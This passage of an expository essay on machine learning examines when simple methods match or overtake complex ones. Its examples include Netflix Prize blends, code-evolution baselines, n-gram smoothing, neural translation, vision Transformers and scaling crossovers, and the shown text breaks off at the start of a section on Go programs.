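Blending works because different models make partly different mistakes. Suppose M models have the same mean squared error E, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The average of their predictions has a mean squared error of E(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M). If ρ is 0.9, two models reduce the squared error by 5% and ten reduce it by 9%, but no number of models can reduce it by more than 10%. So a contestant could nearly always gain a little by adding another model, even a mediocre one, if its mistakes differed enough from those of the other models.

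Teams could gain even more by merging, because each brought models that the other lacked. *The Million Dollar Programming Prize* (Bell, 2009) describes how BellKor lost its lead when the fifth- and sixth-place teams merged and jumped to second, and two other rivals then merged and drew level. BellKor also merged with other teams. *BellKor Wins Netflix $1 Million By 20 Minutes*, a post by eldavojohn on the technology site Slashdot, relayed a description of the finish as an arms race between such coalitions. The winner, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, submitted its entry 20 minutes before a rival coalition that did about equally well.

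The winning entry in the Netflix Prize blended hundreds of models. But a blend of only two methods had an error of 0.88, according to a 2012 Netflix post quoted in Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won*. That is about 7.5% below the error of Cinematch, Netflix's own system, or three-quarters of the required 10% improvement. One method was matrix factorization, which describes each film and each customer by a short list of numbers, and the other was a simple kind of neural network. Contestants improved on Cinematch by more than 8.5% in the first 18 months, then took more than another year to gain the remaining 1.5 points.

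Netflix put those two into production, but its engineers first had to adapt them to handle more than 5 billion ratings and to keep learning as customers added new ones. It never deployed the winning blend. FlowingData's *why 1m netflix algorithm never went to production* (2012) quotes the company's explanation that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". Techdirt adds that Netflix's business and the way customers used it had changed in the meantime. That change would have been a reason not to deploy even a simple winner.

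Greg Linden, who had worked on recommendations at Amazon, worried about the 107-part blend in *bellkor ensemble for recommendations* (2007). He thought it would be hard to explain, would probably overfit, and might need retuning even for a different sample of Netflix's own ratings. The final winner met the 10% target on ratings that Netflix had kept hidden, so overfitting turned out not to be the problem. He was closer to right about the difficulty of reusing the work elsewhere.

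The winning blend was the best design available by the contest's own measure. We can't infer that a simpler system would have won, since nobody found one that did. But the contest didn't penalize complexity. Once Netflix counted the cost of building and running a system, the two-model blend was the better choice.

Blends can also be worth the added complexity. In *The power of ensembles* (2014), Erik Bernhardsson, then at Spotify, argues that combining algorithms works extremely well and describes using a blend to find related musical artists. That blend drew on playlists, play counts and listening sessions, so each model had information that the others lacked.

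### Simple sampling against program evolution

Researchers have recently built complicated systems for program evolution, a search method in which a language model writes programs, a scoring program tests them, and the model then modifies selected ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve drew attention to the approach in 2025 by improving several mathematical bounds. Such systems may use several language models, separate populations of programs, and elaborate rules for choosing which programs to modify. Some have thousands of lines of code.

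In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) point out that researchers often neither ablate these parts nor compare the systems with anything simple. They tested two baselines. Plain sampling gives a language model the same prompt repeatedly, runs all the programs it writes, and keeps the best. Sampling in rounds generates 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran without crashing, and adds them and their scores to the prompt for the next 20. After ten rounds it starts again from scratch. Neither method favours higher-scoring programs until the final choice.

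AlphaEvolve is not publicly available, so the baselines were compared with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same type. The budget was $20 per method for each of nine mathematics problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. The last column shows AlphaEvolve's results, but its budget is unknown and was probably much larger.

| Problem | Better | Plain sampling | Sampling in rounds | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
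|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.522 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8955 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3810 | 0.3809 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
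| Ratio of distances, 16 points | Lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |

Sampling in rounds beat ShinkaEvolve, a larger system, on four of nine problems, tied on two and lost on three. The two had almost the same average rank, at 1.83 for sampling in rounds and 1.89 for ShinkaEvolve. Plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems.

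"Competitive" is about the strongest claim these results support, because Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. They tried to be fair to ShinkaEvolve by adjusting some of its settings when it did badly with the defaults. The $20 runs also fell well short on the kissing number, which is how many equal spheres can touch a central one. None got past 438, while mathematicians already had an arrangement of 592 before AlphaEvolve found one of 593.

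The circle-packing problem shows how much the starting point can matter. The task is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the total of their radii is as large as possible. When ShinkaEvolve started from a program that arranged the circles in rings, two of three runs ended with worse packings. All three runs reached a total of 2.63598 when they started from an almost empty program. Plain sampling also reached that total with 1,000 programs, once the prompt included a function that computes the best radii for any given set of centres.

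Gideoni and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other kinds of task. In one, automatic methods designed scaffolds for answering questions from the AIME mathematics competition. Scaffolds are programs that control what a language model is asked and how its answers are combined. All the automatic methods chose scaffolds whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points on the next year's questions. The best scaffold was a hand-written one that asks the model the same question ten times and takes the most common answer. The automatic methods had chosen scaffolds by taking the highest of dozens of noisy scores, so they mostly picked lucky ones.

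The other task was a set of ten machine learning competitions with a 24-hour limit. Sampling in rounds matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on six of the ten, and plain sampling did so on three. For this task, the baselines needed an extra loop that fixed programs until they ran, because the first attempts almost never worked.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four program-evolution systems. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines a system added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier. Adjusting numerical constants was the most common kind of edit, although changes to the program's structure were more likely to raise the score.

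The researchers also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematics problems and tuned only the constants, using 24 trials for each program. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best score of the whole run, so ordinary tuning could often have achieved most of what the later part of a run did. The best programs on mathematics problems were also about a third longer than the starting programs and had about 70% more numerical constants.

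### Searching a space and changing it

Every method in the table got 0.3521 on the uncertainty inequality, which suggests that something other than the search method was limiting the result. Gideoni and colleagues changed the search space, which is the set of solutions that a given formulation of a problem allows.

The problem concerns a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Both must be symmetric about zero and not positive at zero. Let A(f) be the distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. The aim is to find a function that makes the product A(f)A(f̂) as small as possible. The product can't be smaller than some constant C, so its value for any suitable function is an upper limit on C.

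AlphaEvolve and its predecessors didn't search all such functions. They considered only those of the form

f(x) = (α₀H₀ + α₁H₄ + α₂H₈ + α₃H₁₂) e^(−πx²)

where the H's are standard polynomials, called Hermite polynomials, evaluated at √(2π)x. These functions are equal to their own Fourier transforms, so the search only has to choose the coefficients α. AlphaEvolve lowered the limit within this formulation from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

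Gideoni and colleagues allowed four more terms, up to α₇, and rescaled the polynomials so that the computer could handle them accurately. The two baselines and ShinkaEvolve all then found 0.3482 for the same $20. This improvement of 0.0039 was about 20 times AlphaEvolve's improvement within the old formulation. The new space contains the old one, because setting the extra coefficients to zero gives the original functions, but no search of the old space could have found a function that needs α₇.

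In the NK model, searching means moving between designs that already exist, and changing the space means adding a part that nobody had considered. The new part gives the old peak a new neighbour, which may be higher. A random addition probably won't help. If a fully random ten-part system gets an eleventh part, the chance that the new neighbour is higher than a given old peak is 1 in 12. Choosing a better addition takes some knowledge of the problem, which people supplied in this experiment.

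Mathematicians had already beaten 0.3482 by changing the space in other ways. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a formulation that uses a different family of polynomials and searches over the points where the function touches zero. Earlier work had used it to get 0.32831. Using the same formulation, AlphaEvolve matched that result with six such points and reached 0.321591 with twelve. *Positive quasimodular forms and the sign uncertainty principle* (2026) still lists AlphaEvolve's result as the best known. An unpublished result of 0.3102 appears to come from a function that this formulation doesn't describe well.

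This history supports the argument about search spaces, but it is stronger evidence than the $20 experiment that the search itself helps. Conventional methods for placing the points need much more computation as the polynomials grow, and AlphaEvolve quickly got useful results for larger polynomials. A sophisticated search can be worth using in a large space, though we can't tell from these results whether simple sampling would have done as well here.

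### Why researchers keep adding parts

Researchers often blame reviewers for the preference for complexity. Yan complains that reviewers fault simple methods, and Lipton and Steinhardt complain that reviewers reward technical novelty. Both complaints are based on experience rather than measurement. After publishing many papers on small models that other people mostly ignored, Menzies (2023) suspects in *Model Review* that research culture "encourages and rewards complexity".

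The figures in Menzies describe what authors did. They come from the survey in which only 5% of software engineering papers on language models compared them with a simpler method. One of those papers ran the simpler method with its default settings, although earlier work had shown that tuning could improve it dramatically. Reviewers evidently accepted papers without such comparisons, but that could be because they didn't think to ask for them.

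In 2012 the mathematician Kimmo Eriksson tested something closer to a taste for complexity. He had people with postgraduate degrees rate summaries of research papers, some with an added sentence containing a meaningless equation. The equation raised the ratings overall, but not among people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. Most reviewers of machine learning papers belong to that group, so the experiment only weakly supports the complaint.

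John Langford, a machine learning researcher, has a different explanation for how reviewing keeps a field stuck. In his view, the easiest way to get a paper accepted is to make progress on a standard problem that reviewers already know. A new formulation is hard to explain, and a reviewer with little time is likely to assume that the paper uses a familiar one. If the standard problem is a poor model of the real problem, the field can get stuck in what Langford calls a local minimum of the research process.

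When Langford wrote, speech recognition and machine translation still worked poorly. A commenter replied that designing features by hand was the wrong approach to vision and language. But anyone who started again without hand-designed features, the commenter added, would get worse results at first and seem to be going backwards. Deep learning later proved the commenter right about features. The initial drop is the same obstacle as the score of 75 or 76 between the full three-part system and the better one, except that getting past it may take more data and compute.

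People also tend to overlook the option of removing something, as Gabrielle Adams and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2021. In one experiment, participants had to strengthen a Lego structure whose roof rested on a single block. They would earn a dollar if they succeeded, minus ten cents for each brick they added. The best solution was to remove the block and let the roof sit on the layer below. Only 41% of participants did this, but 61% did when the instructions mentioned that removing pieces was free. The researchers also found that only 11% of the suggestions sent to a new university president for improving the university involved getting rid of something.

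The effect of the reminder suggests that many participants hadn't thought of subtraction, rather than considered and rejected it. None of the experiments involved researchers working on their own systems, so the size of the effect in machine learning is unknown. An ablation may serve as a similar reminder, but ablations usually remove one part at a time, which in the three-part example would only have supported keeping the full system.

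In a 2020 essay, Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, described an external cause that she called the "hardware lottery". This is the tendency for an idea to win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is the best idea. Researchers knew how to train neural networks with several layers by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were slow at the large matrix multiplications this required. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, Hooker notes, researchers did a similar task with two processor cores and four graphics chips, a type of chip developed for video games.

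Hardware then acts like one more part that everything else depends on. A method that needs a different chip looks bad on the existing one, and nobody has much reason to build the new chip until the method looks good. This can happen with simple methods as well as complex ones. Graphics chips suit any recipe made up mostly of large matrix multiplications, including a very simple one such as pretraining a Transformer, and they could make it just as hard to abandon. Also, Hooker's main example is an idea that eventually got the hardware it needed, and it is much harder to identify ideas that would have worked but never got theirs.

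## How a simple approach starts behind and overtakes

Replacing a complex system with a simple one often lowers the score at first, and recovering may take more data or compute than researchers have. Whether it is worth waiting depends on how fast each approach improves as data and compute increase. If the simple one improves faster, it may eventually overtake the complex one. The amount of data or compute at which this happens is called the crossover.

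### A worked example

In many experiments a method's error falls roughly as a power law:

error = a·C^(−b)

Here C is compute as a multiple of today's budget, a is the error at today's budget, and b determines how quickly the error falls as compute grows. Ten times the compute cuts the error by 11% if b = 0.05 and by 29% if b = 0.15.

Suppose a complex system has an error of 20·C^(−0.05) and a simple one has an error of 25·C^(−0.15). They draw level when

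20·C^(−0.05) = 25·C^(−0.15), so C^0.10 = 1.25 and C = 1.25^10 ≈ 9.3

The last column shows the same simple system with a starting error of 30 instead of 25:

| Compute (today = 1) | Complex | Simple, from 25 | Simple, from 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25.2 | 49.9 | 59.9 |
| 0.1 | 22.4 | 35.3 | 42.4 |
| 1 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 30.0 |
| 10 | 17.8 | 17.7 | 21.2 |
| 100 | 15.9 | 12.5 | 15.0 |

If the starting error is 30, the crossover moves to 1.5^10, or about 58 times today's compute. A starting error one-fifth higher thus raises the compute needed to reach the crossover about sixfold. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate that the compute used for notable AI models has grown about 4.1 times a year. At that rate, compute would reach the first crossover in about 19 months and the second in nearly three years.

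A comparison at one scale can mislead in either direction. The complex system wins today's test, and it wins by more in a small pilot with a hundredth of the compute, where the simple system makes twice as many errors. A laboratory with 100 times today's compute would get the opposite result and might recommend the simple system to everyone, including people with too little compute for it to be the better choice.

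Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* gives the usual explanation for the simple method's steeper line, which is that hand-built knowledge helps when data and compute are scarce but gets in the way later. A method without that knowledge needs data to learn it, but can also learn things the designers didn't know. The power law doesn't depend on this explanation, and a complex method could just as well have the steeper line. The simple method would then be ahead only on small budgets.

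### A billion words of text

Around 2000, researchers usually compared methods for language tasks after training them on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, tested the effect of training on more. The task was to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". This task needs no human labelling, because any well-edited text already contains the right word.

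"Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation" (Banko and Brill, 2001) tested four learning programs on choosing which of several easily confused words, such as "to", "too" and "two", belongs in a gap in a sentence. The programs were trained on larger and larger portions of a billion-word collection, about a thousand times as much text as anyone had used for this task. Three used words and phrases near the gap, while the fourth used only the word before it and the word after. Accuracy was still rising at a billion words, by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in text.

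With a thousand times more text, the error on "then" and "than" fell from 3.8% to 1.2%, and on "among" and "between" from 18.2% to 9.8%. If error followed a power law in data, rather than compute, the exponents would be about 0.16 for the first pair of words and 0.09 for the second. The exponent can therefore differ a lot between two very similar tasks, and a crossover measured on one may come much earlier or later on the other.

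Banko and Brill also tested a more complex method, voting, which combines the scores of three programs. On very small collections of text, voting beat any of the three programs alone. Beyond a million words it added little, and on the largest collections it lowered accuracy.

This is because combining models helps only if they make different mistakes, which also limited the blends in the Netflix Prize. As the training data grew from a million words to a billion, the share of one program's mistakes that a second program got right fell from 26% to 16%. The comparison between combined and single programs slightly favours the single ones, because Banko and Brill plotted whichever one did best at each size, while a user would have to pick one in advance.

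They recommended that the field spend more effort building large labelled collections and less comparing methods on small ones. In 2009 three Google researchers, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, made a broader claim. Anderson (2015), in *Creating a Data-Driven Organization*, summarises it as the view that a simple model with plenty of data beats an elaborate one with less. That could be true even if the elaborate model did better whenever both had the same amount of data, so it is a good reason to collect data but doesn't show that a simple model overtakes an elaborate one as the data for both grows.

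### Stupid Backoff and Kneser-Ney smoothing

Before neural networks became standard, most language models worked by counting n-grams, which are sequences of n words. Many valid sequences never appear in the training text, so a model needs a rule for scoring them, called smoothing.

Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, proposed a very crude rule and named it Stupid Backoff. The score S of a word w after some context is:

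- S(w | context) = count(context followed by w) / count(context), if the sequence appears in the training text
- S(w | context) = 0.4 × S(w | the context without its first word), if it doesn't

Suppose "sat on the" appears 200 times in the training text and "sat on the mat" 30 times. Then "mat" scores 30/200, or 0.15. If "sat on the piano" never appears, the program drops "sat" and uses only "on the". If "piano" follows "on the" 500 times in a million, its score is 0.4 × 0.0005, or 0.0002.

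The standard method, Kneser-Ney smoothing, is more complicated. It subtracts a little from every count and gives the freed probability to sequences that never appeared. When it falls back to a shorter context, it scores a word by how many different words come before it instead of how often it occurs. "Francisco" may be common in a text, but it nearly always follows "San", so it is a poor guess after anything else. Kneser-Ney also makes the probabilities for each context add up to 1, which requires summing over every word that can follow.

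Stupid Backoff skips the calculations that would make its scores sum to one, so the scores aren't probabilities. A translation program can still use them, because it only needs to rank candidate sentences. On 31 billion words, training on 400 machines took two days with Kneser-Ney and eight hours with Stupid Backoff. Brants and colleagues found that Stupid Backoff's translation quality approached Kneser-Ney's as the amount of text grew. They also ran Stupid Backoff on 1.8 trillion words, where they didn't attempt Kneser-Ney.

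This result falls short of overtaking, because Kneser-Ney remained at least competitive when given the same text. Stupid Backoff's advantage was that it could use text that took too much compute to process with Kneser-Ney. A simple method can therefore overtake a complex one at equal compute but not at equal data, so whether a graph shows a crossover can depend on which of the two is on its horizontal axis.

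A simple method can also lose its advantage in computation if somebody makes the complex method more efficient. In *Scalable Modified Kneser-Ney Language Model Estimation* (2013), Heafield, Pouzyrevsky and colleagues reorganised the Kneser-Ney calculation to sort the data on disk and read through it in order, without keeping everything in memory. One machine processed 126 billion words in 2.8 days. That was four times as much text as in 2007, in under 1% of the machine time, though on newer hardware. Heafield and colleagues agreed that Stupid Backoff still needed less computation but argued that Kneser-Ney was now "cheap enough".

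Adding their large model to a translation system that already used 7 billion words of English raised its score by 0.8 points when translating from each of three languages. They didn't test Stupid Backoff on the same text, so the gain shows the value of more text but not which method is better. A year later, a team that again included Heafield built a Kneser-Ney model on 975 billion words. The question of which method was better was never really settled, because neural language models soon replaced both.

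### Neural and phrase-based translation

Neural machine translation is a much clearer example of a simpler method starting behind and overtaking. The older phrase-based systems had separate components for matching phrases between languages, reordering them and scoring the fluency of the result. A neural system trains a single network on pairs of sentences, so the method is simpler even though the network is harder to interpret.

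Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained both kinds on English and Spanish text, starting with 1/1,024 of their data and doubling the amount until they had used it all. The score is BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. These are three of the eleven sizes:

| English words in the training data | Phrase-based | Neural |
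|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 24.1 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 385.7 million | 28.4 | 31.1 |

The neural system moved ahead at about 15 million words of training data. When trained on the smallest set, it turned a sentence about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election into fluent but unrelated Spanish about a coordinating body and self-determination. When trained on 1/32 of the data, it translated the same sentence well.

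Both systems gained less from each doubling of the training data as the dataset grew. The neural system gained an average of 4 BLEU points per doubling up to 24.1 million words and about 1.35 after that. Anyone extending the early trend would have predicted a score of about 42 with all the data, 11 points too high. The phrase-based system's gains also slowed, from about 1.4 points per doubling to 0.9, so the neural system's lead kept growing, but much more slowly than the early results suggested.

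The crossover also depended on what other data each system had. Phrase-based systems can learn fluency from Spanish text that has no English translation. With a language model trained on 2 billion words of such text, the phrase-based system reached 30.4 on the full data, only 0.7 points behind, and the crossover came later than 15 million words.

Which system does better also depends on the test text. When Koehn and Knowles trained German-English systems on one kind of text and tested them on another, the neural systems did worse than the phrase-based ones in almost every case. Trained on medical documents and tested on legal ones, the neural system scored 3.9 and the phrase-based system scored 10.2. Their scores were much closer on medical text.

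Koehn and Knowles had mostly used the neural software's default settings. In 2019 Rico Sennrich and Biao Zhang adapted the settings to small datasets and found that neural translation from German could beat phrase-based translation with only about 100,000 words of training data. The languages and test data were different, so this figure isn't directly comparable with Koehn and Knowles's 15 million words, but it shows that neural translation didn't always need that much data to overtake.

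Since then, according to *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026), people have adopted large language models as unified systems for translating many languages because of their strong results. These more general models have no separate translation component, but they need far more training text than either 2017 system.

### Vision Transformers and convolutional networks

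For most of the 2010s, the standard network for images was the convolutional network, or ConvNet. It slides small filters across the image, which builds in the assumption that nearby pixels are related. *ConvNets vs. Transformers* (2021) calls this assumption a "fundamental constraint" that makes it harder for ConvNets to connect distant parts of an image.

A vision Transformer uses much less of such knowledge. It cuts the image into square patches and feeds them to a Transformer roughly as if they were words. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google compared vision Transformers with ResNets, a widely used family of ConvNets. They trained both on random subsets of a collection of about 300 million labelled images. A small vision Transformer did much worse than a ResNet of similar speed when trained on 9 million images, but better when trained on 90 million or more. The same happened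 with a larger vision Transformer and ResNet.

After training on the full collection, their largest vision Transformer reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs. A large ResNet reached 87.54% with about four times as much training compute. They also tested hybrids that put a ConvNet in front of the Transformer. These did slightly better on small compute budgets, but the advantage vanished for larger models, much as the benefit of voting had for Banko and Brill.

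The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) concluded that vision Transformers scale better than ConvNets and beat ResNets by a significant margin with larger models and datasets. But ResNets dated from 2015, and researchers had kept improving ConvNets since then. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) combined design choices that others had tested separately over the previous decade, and the resulting ConvNet competed well with leading vision Transformers. Updating the training recipe alone raised an ordinary ResNet's ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%.

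That left open whether Transformers would win with enough data. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained a newer family of ConvNets on about 4 billion labelled images, using between 400 and 110,000 core-hours on specialised chips. The error measure fell along a power law across this range, and the best network reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet. With comparable amounts of computing, the ConvNets matched the published results of vision Transformers.

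Smith and colleagues compared their networks with results from other papers, so their work gives reason to doubt that Transformers have a large advantage but doesn't measure the gap precisely. The 2020 crossover held for the networks that Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested, but it was a mistake to read it as a limit on convolution in general. The assumption that nearby pixels belong together is mostly true of photographs, so it may reduce the data needed early on without doing much harm later. Hand-built knowledge should hold a method back only when it is wrong or rules out something useful.

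Vision Transformers remained popular anyway, and many chatbots use them to process images. Using one architecture for both text and images has practical advantages even if it doesn't affect accuracy.

### Progress that depends on scale

Gundlach and colleagues studied how much of the progress in language models depends on scale. By an earlier estimate, better methods cut the compute needed to pretrain a model to a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. That gain could have come from many small improvements, each equally useful at any scale, or from a few changes whose benefits grew with compute.

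They first tested small improvements, such as different optimizers and activation functions (the simple formulas that a network applies between layers), one at a time on a small Transformer. Most saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing an LSTM with a Transformer, gave a predicted 21.7-fold improvement in compute efficiency. All the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement because the gains overlapped, as they often do in ablations.

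Then they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a better loss of 4.4. When they removed four of the improvements made to Transformers since 2017, the Transformer was less efficient but improved at nearly the same rate with more compute. The change of architecture therefore seems to have altered the exponent b, while the later improvements mostly altered the starting point a.

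The Transformer's lead widened with size, but it was already ahead at the smallest size they tested. The comparison also isn't clearly one of simple against complex methods, because an LSTM doesn't need many more separately designed parts than a Transformer. But it shows how small experiments can lead researchers to rank improvements wrongly. On a small enough budget, a change that gives a 7.9-fold gain could look only a few times better than a routine one that gives a 2-fold gain, even if it would give a gain of hundreds of times on a large budget. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that some methods might make small models worse and large ones better, and a laboratory that tests only small models would discard them.

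For the compute budgets of 2023, they estimate a total gain of about 3,360 times. Replacing LSTMs with early Transformers contributes a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributes a factor of 3.7, and improvements that don't depend on scale contribute a factor of 2.6. On a very small budget, the total gain since 2012 might be only about 20 times, which is less than the 32 times that Moore's law, the historical doubling of computing power about every two years, would have provided over ten years.

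These figures are very uncertain, because the largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and the 2023 estimates are for vastly larger models. Gundlach and colleagues also admit that better settings might make LSTMs scale better. They found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers spent years working out how to scale Transformers. If better settings do exist, researchers have again tuned the LSTM too little, as Melis and colleagues found in 2017.

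They ran no experiments on training data either, which may be important given Dwarkesh Patel and Han's September 2026 argument, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. Crossovers also occur among optimizers, as when ADANA overtook Muon in Everett and Qiu's longer training runs.

If exponents differ, even the speed of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. These models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs trained on the same compute grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2.

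### Predicting a crossover

To predict a crossover, researchers can train both methods at several small scales and extend the trends. In the worked example, the simple system's error is 1.98 times the complex one's at a hundredth of today's compute, 1.57 times at a tenth and 1.25 times at today's level. The ratio falls by about a fifth with each tenfold increase in compute. Another tenfold increase would bring it to 0.99, so the simple system should overtake the complex one just before that point.

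Small measurement errors can greatly change the predicted crossover. Suppose a researcher extends a line through the first and last of those measurements. If random variation between runs makes the simple system's error today look like 26 instead of 25, the predicted crossover moves from 9 to about 18 times today's compute. If it looks like 24, the prediction is about 5 times. Repeating the runs helps, and so does using a wider range of scales, because the same measurement error then tilts the line less.

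The researcher also has to retune both methods at each scale, as the dispute over Muon and AdamW showed. A comparison that reuses the small model's settings could therefore hide a crossover or produce a false one.

A well-known error of this kind affected the whole field. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan fitted scaling laws to language models and recommended spending most additional compute on larger models, with a smaller increase in training text. In 2022 a DeepMind team found that model size and training text should grow in proportion, and trained a model called Chinchilla that way. Gundlach and colleagues describe later work that traced much of the disagreement to the small models in the first study, some parameters that Kaplan's team hadn't counted, and a setting the team kept fixed at every model size. The two recommendations are about equally efficient within the range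 that Kaplan's team tested. Their efficiency differs only for larger models, so more tests in the same range would have done little to expose the problem.

Trends can also bend. Many tasks have a floor that a method can't get below, either because the data are unpredictable or because the method can't represent the answer. Suppose the simple system's true error is 15 + 10·C^(−0.3), so it can never fall below 15:

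| Compute (today = 1) | Complex | Simple, no floor | Simple, floor of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.4 | 35.3 | 35.0 |
| 1 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 10 | 17.8 | 17.7 | 20.0 |
| 100 | 15.9 | 12.5 | 17.5 |

The two versions of the simple system are almost indistinguishable at a tenth of today's compute and at today's level, but only one ever overtakes the complex system, at 9.3 times today's compute. A measurement at a hundredth of today's compute would separate them somewhat (49.9 against 54.8), but a researcher would know what the difference meant only if they thought to fit a floor.

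A better check is to write down a prediction for a larger run before doing it. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 in 2023, and accurately predicted the final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. That prediction was for one method, using the same recipe at every size. Predicting a crossover is harder because it depends on the difference between two trends, and a small error in either can move it a long way. But a researcher doesn't always need to know exactly where the crossover is. If the gap narrows steadily over a hundredfold range of compute, and one more run at three times the compute matches the prediction, it is reasonable to bet on the simple method. If the gap stays the same, there is little reason to wait for the simple method to catch up.

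### Crossovers that never came

Banko and Brill tried to get the benefit of a billion labelled words from only a million correctly labelled ones. They trained ten classifiers on the million, had them label the rest of the text, and added to the training data only the examples on which all ten agreed. If this had worked as well as real labels, this cheap approach would have overtaken any method that relied on people to label data.

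For "then" and "than", accuracy rose from 96.2% to 97.2% as the amount of text grew to 100 million words, then fell to 95.9% at 500 million. Real labels for the full billion words gave 98.8%. When the classifiers added every example, including those they disagreed about, accuracy at 500 million words fell to 76.0%. The mistakes in the labels eventually outweighed the benefit of more data. Developers now train language models on text that other models wrote, but they usually rely on a stronger model or check the answers.

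MLP-Mixer, which Ilya Tolstikhin and colleagues at Google published in 2021, seemed a better candidate. It removes even more image-processing machinery than a vision Transformer does, with no convolutions in the usual sense and no attention, which a Transformer uses to weigh how relevant patches are to each other. It just alternates between mixing information across patches and within each patch.

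On small datasets, MLP-Mixer did worse than vision Transformers, but it seemed to gain even more from additional data. After training on 300 million images, the largest version reached 87.94% on ImageNet, compared with 88.55% for the largest vision Transformer. Anyone who had accepted the argument for vision Transformers a year earlier had some reason to expect MLP-Mixer to overtake them. Yet the field stayed with Transformers. Perhaps MLP-Mixer would have done better with more data, but few laboratories could afford to test this, and matching an established method is a weak reason to switch.

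For some other methods, the gap grew with scale. Researchers have long looked for learning rules that resemble learning in the brain more closely than backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients. Several did nearly as well as backpropagation on small images of handwritten digits. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested some of them on harder datasets, where they fell further behind, with a very large gap on ImageNet. The small test had made these methods look closer to backpropagation than they were, which is the less familiar way for such a test to mislead.

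We don't know what share of promising simple methods eventually overtake more complex ones. Those that succeed become famous, and researchers usually abandon the rest without publishing the curves that would show where they stopped improving. A researcher therefore can't estimate how likely the next crossover is from a list of past ones, like those in translation and vision. It is more useful to ask how far away the crossover would be and whether the complex method could improve in the meantime, as Kneser-Ney smoothing and ConvNets both did.

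## Systems that lost parts as they improved: Go, protein structure and coding agents

Several well-known AI systems improved from one version to the next while their designers removed parts. How strongly this supports the idea that simplification marks progress depends on why the removals worked. The part may have been holding the system back. More compute or a better model may have made the part unnecessary, so that removing it does little harm to performance. Or the complex system may have produced the data a simple one needed and given researchers the confidence to try it. A researcher should remove a harmful part today, but keep a useful one until there is enough compute to do without it. If the simple system has to learn from the complex one, researchers have to build the complex one first.

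### Go: from AlphaGo to MuZero

In Go, two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, no scientist had found rules of thumb that worked for a game this subtle, so programs had to learn from games.

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. Its policy network had learned to predict strong players' moves from about 30 million positions in human games. The network's input included dozens of hand-designed features, such as whether a group of stones could escape a common kind of chase. A separate value network estimated who would win. AlphaGo also used rollouts, in which a crude but fast program plays a position out to the end. It then scored the position as

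V = (1 − λ)v + λz

where v is the value network's estimate, z is the result of the rollout, and λ was 0.5.

AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017 and learned only by playing itself, starting from random moves. Its input was the stones on the board, now and over the last few moves. A single network produced both move probabilities p and an estimate v of the result. Before each move, the program used the network to search 1,600 continuations, which gave it a better set of move preferences, π. After the game ended with result z (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), training minimised

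(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The network thus learned to guess immediately what the search had worked out slowly, and the improved network made the next search stronger.

| System | Removed | Added | Result in Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | – | – | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
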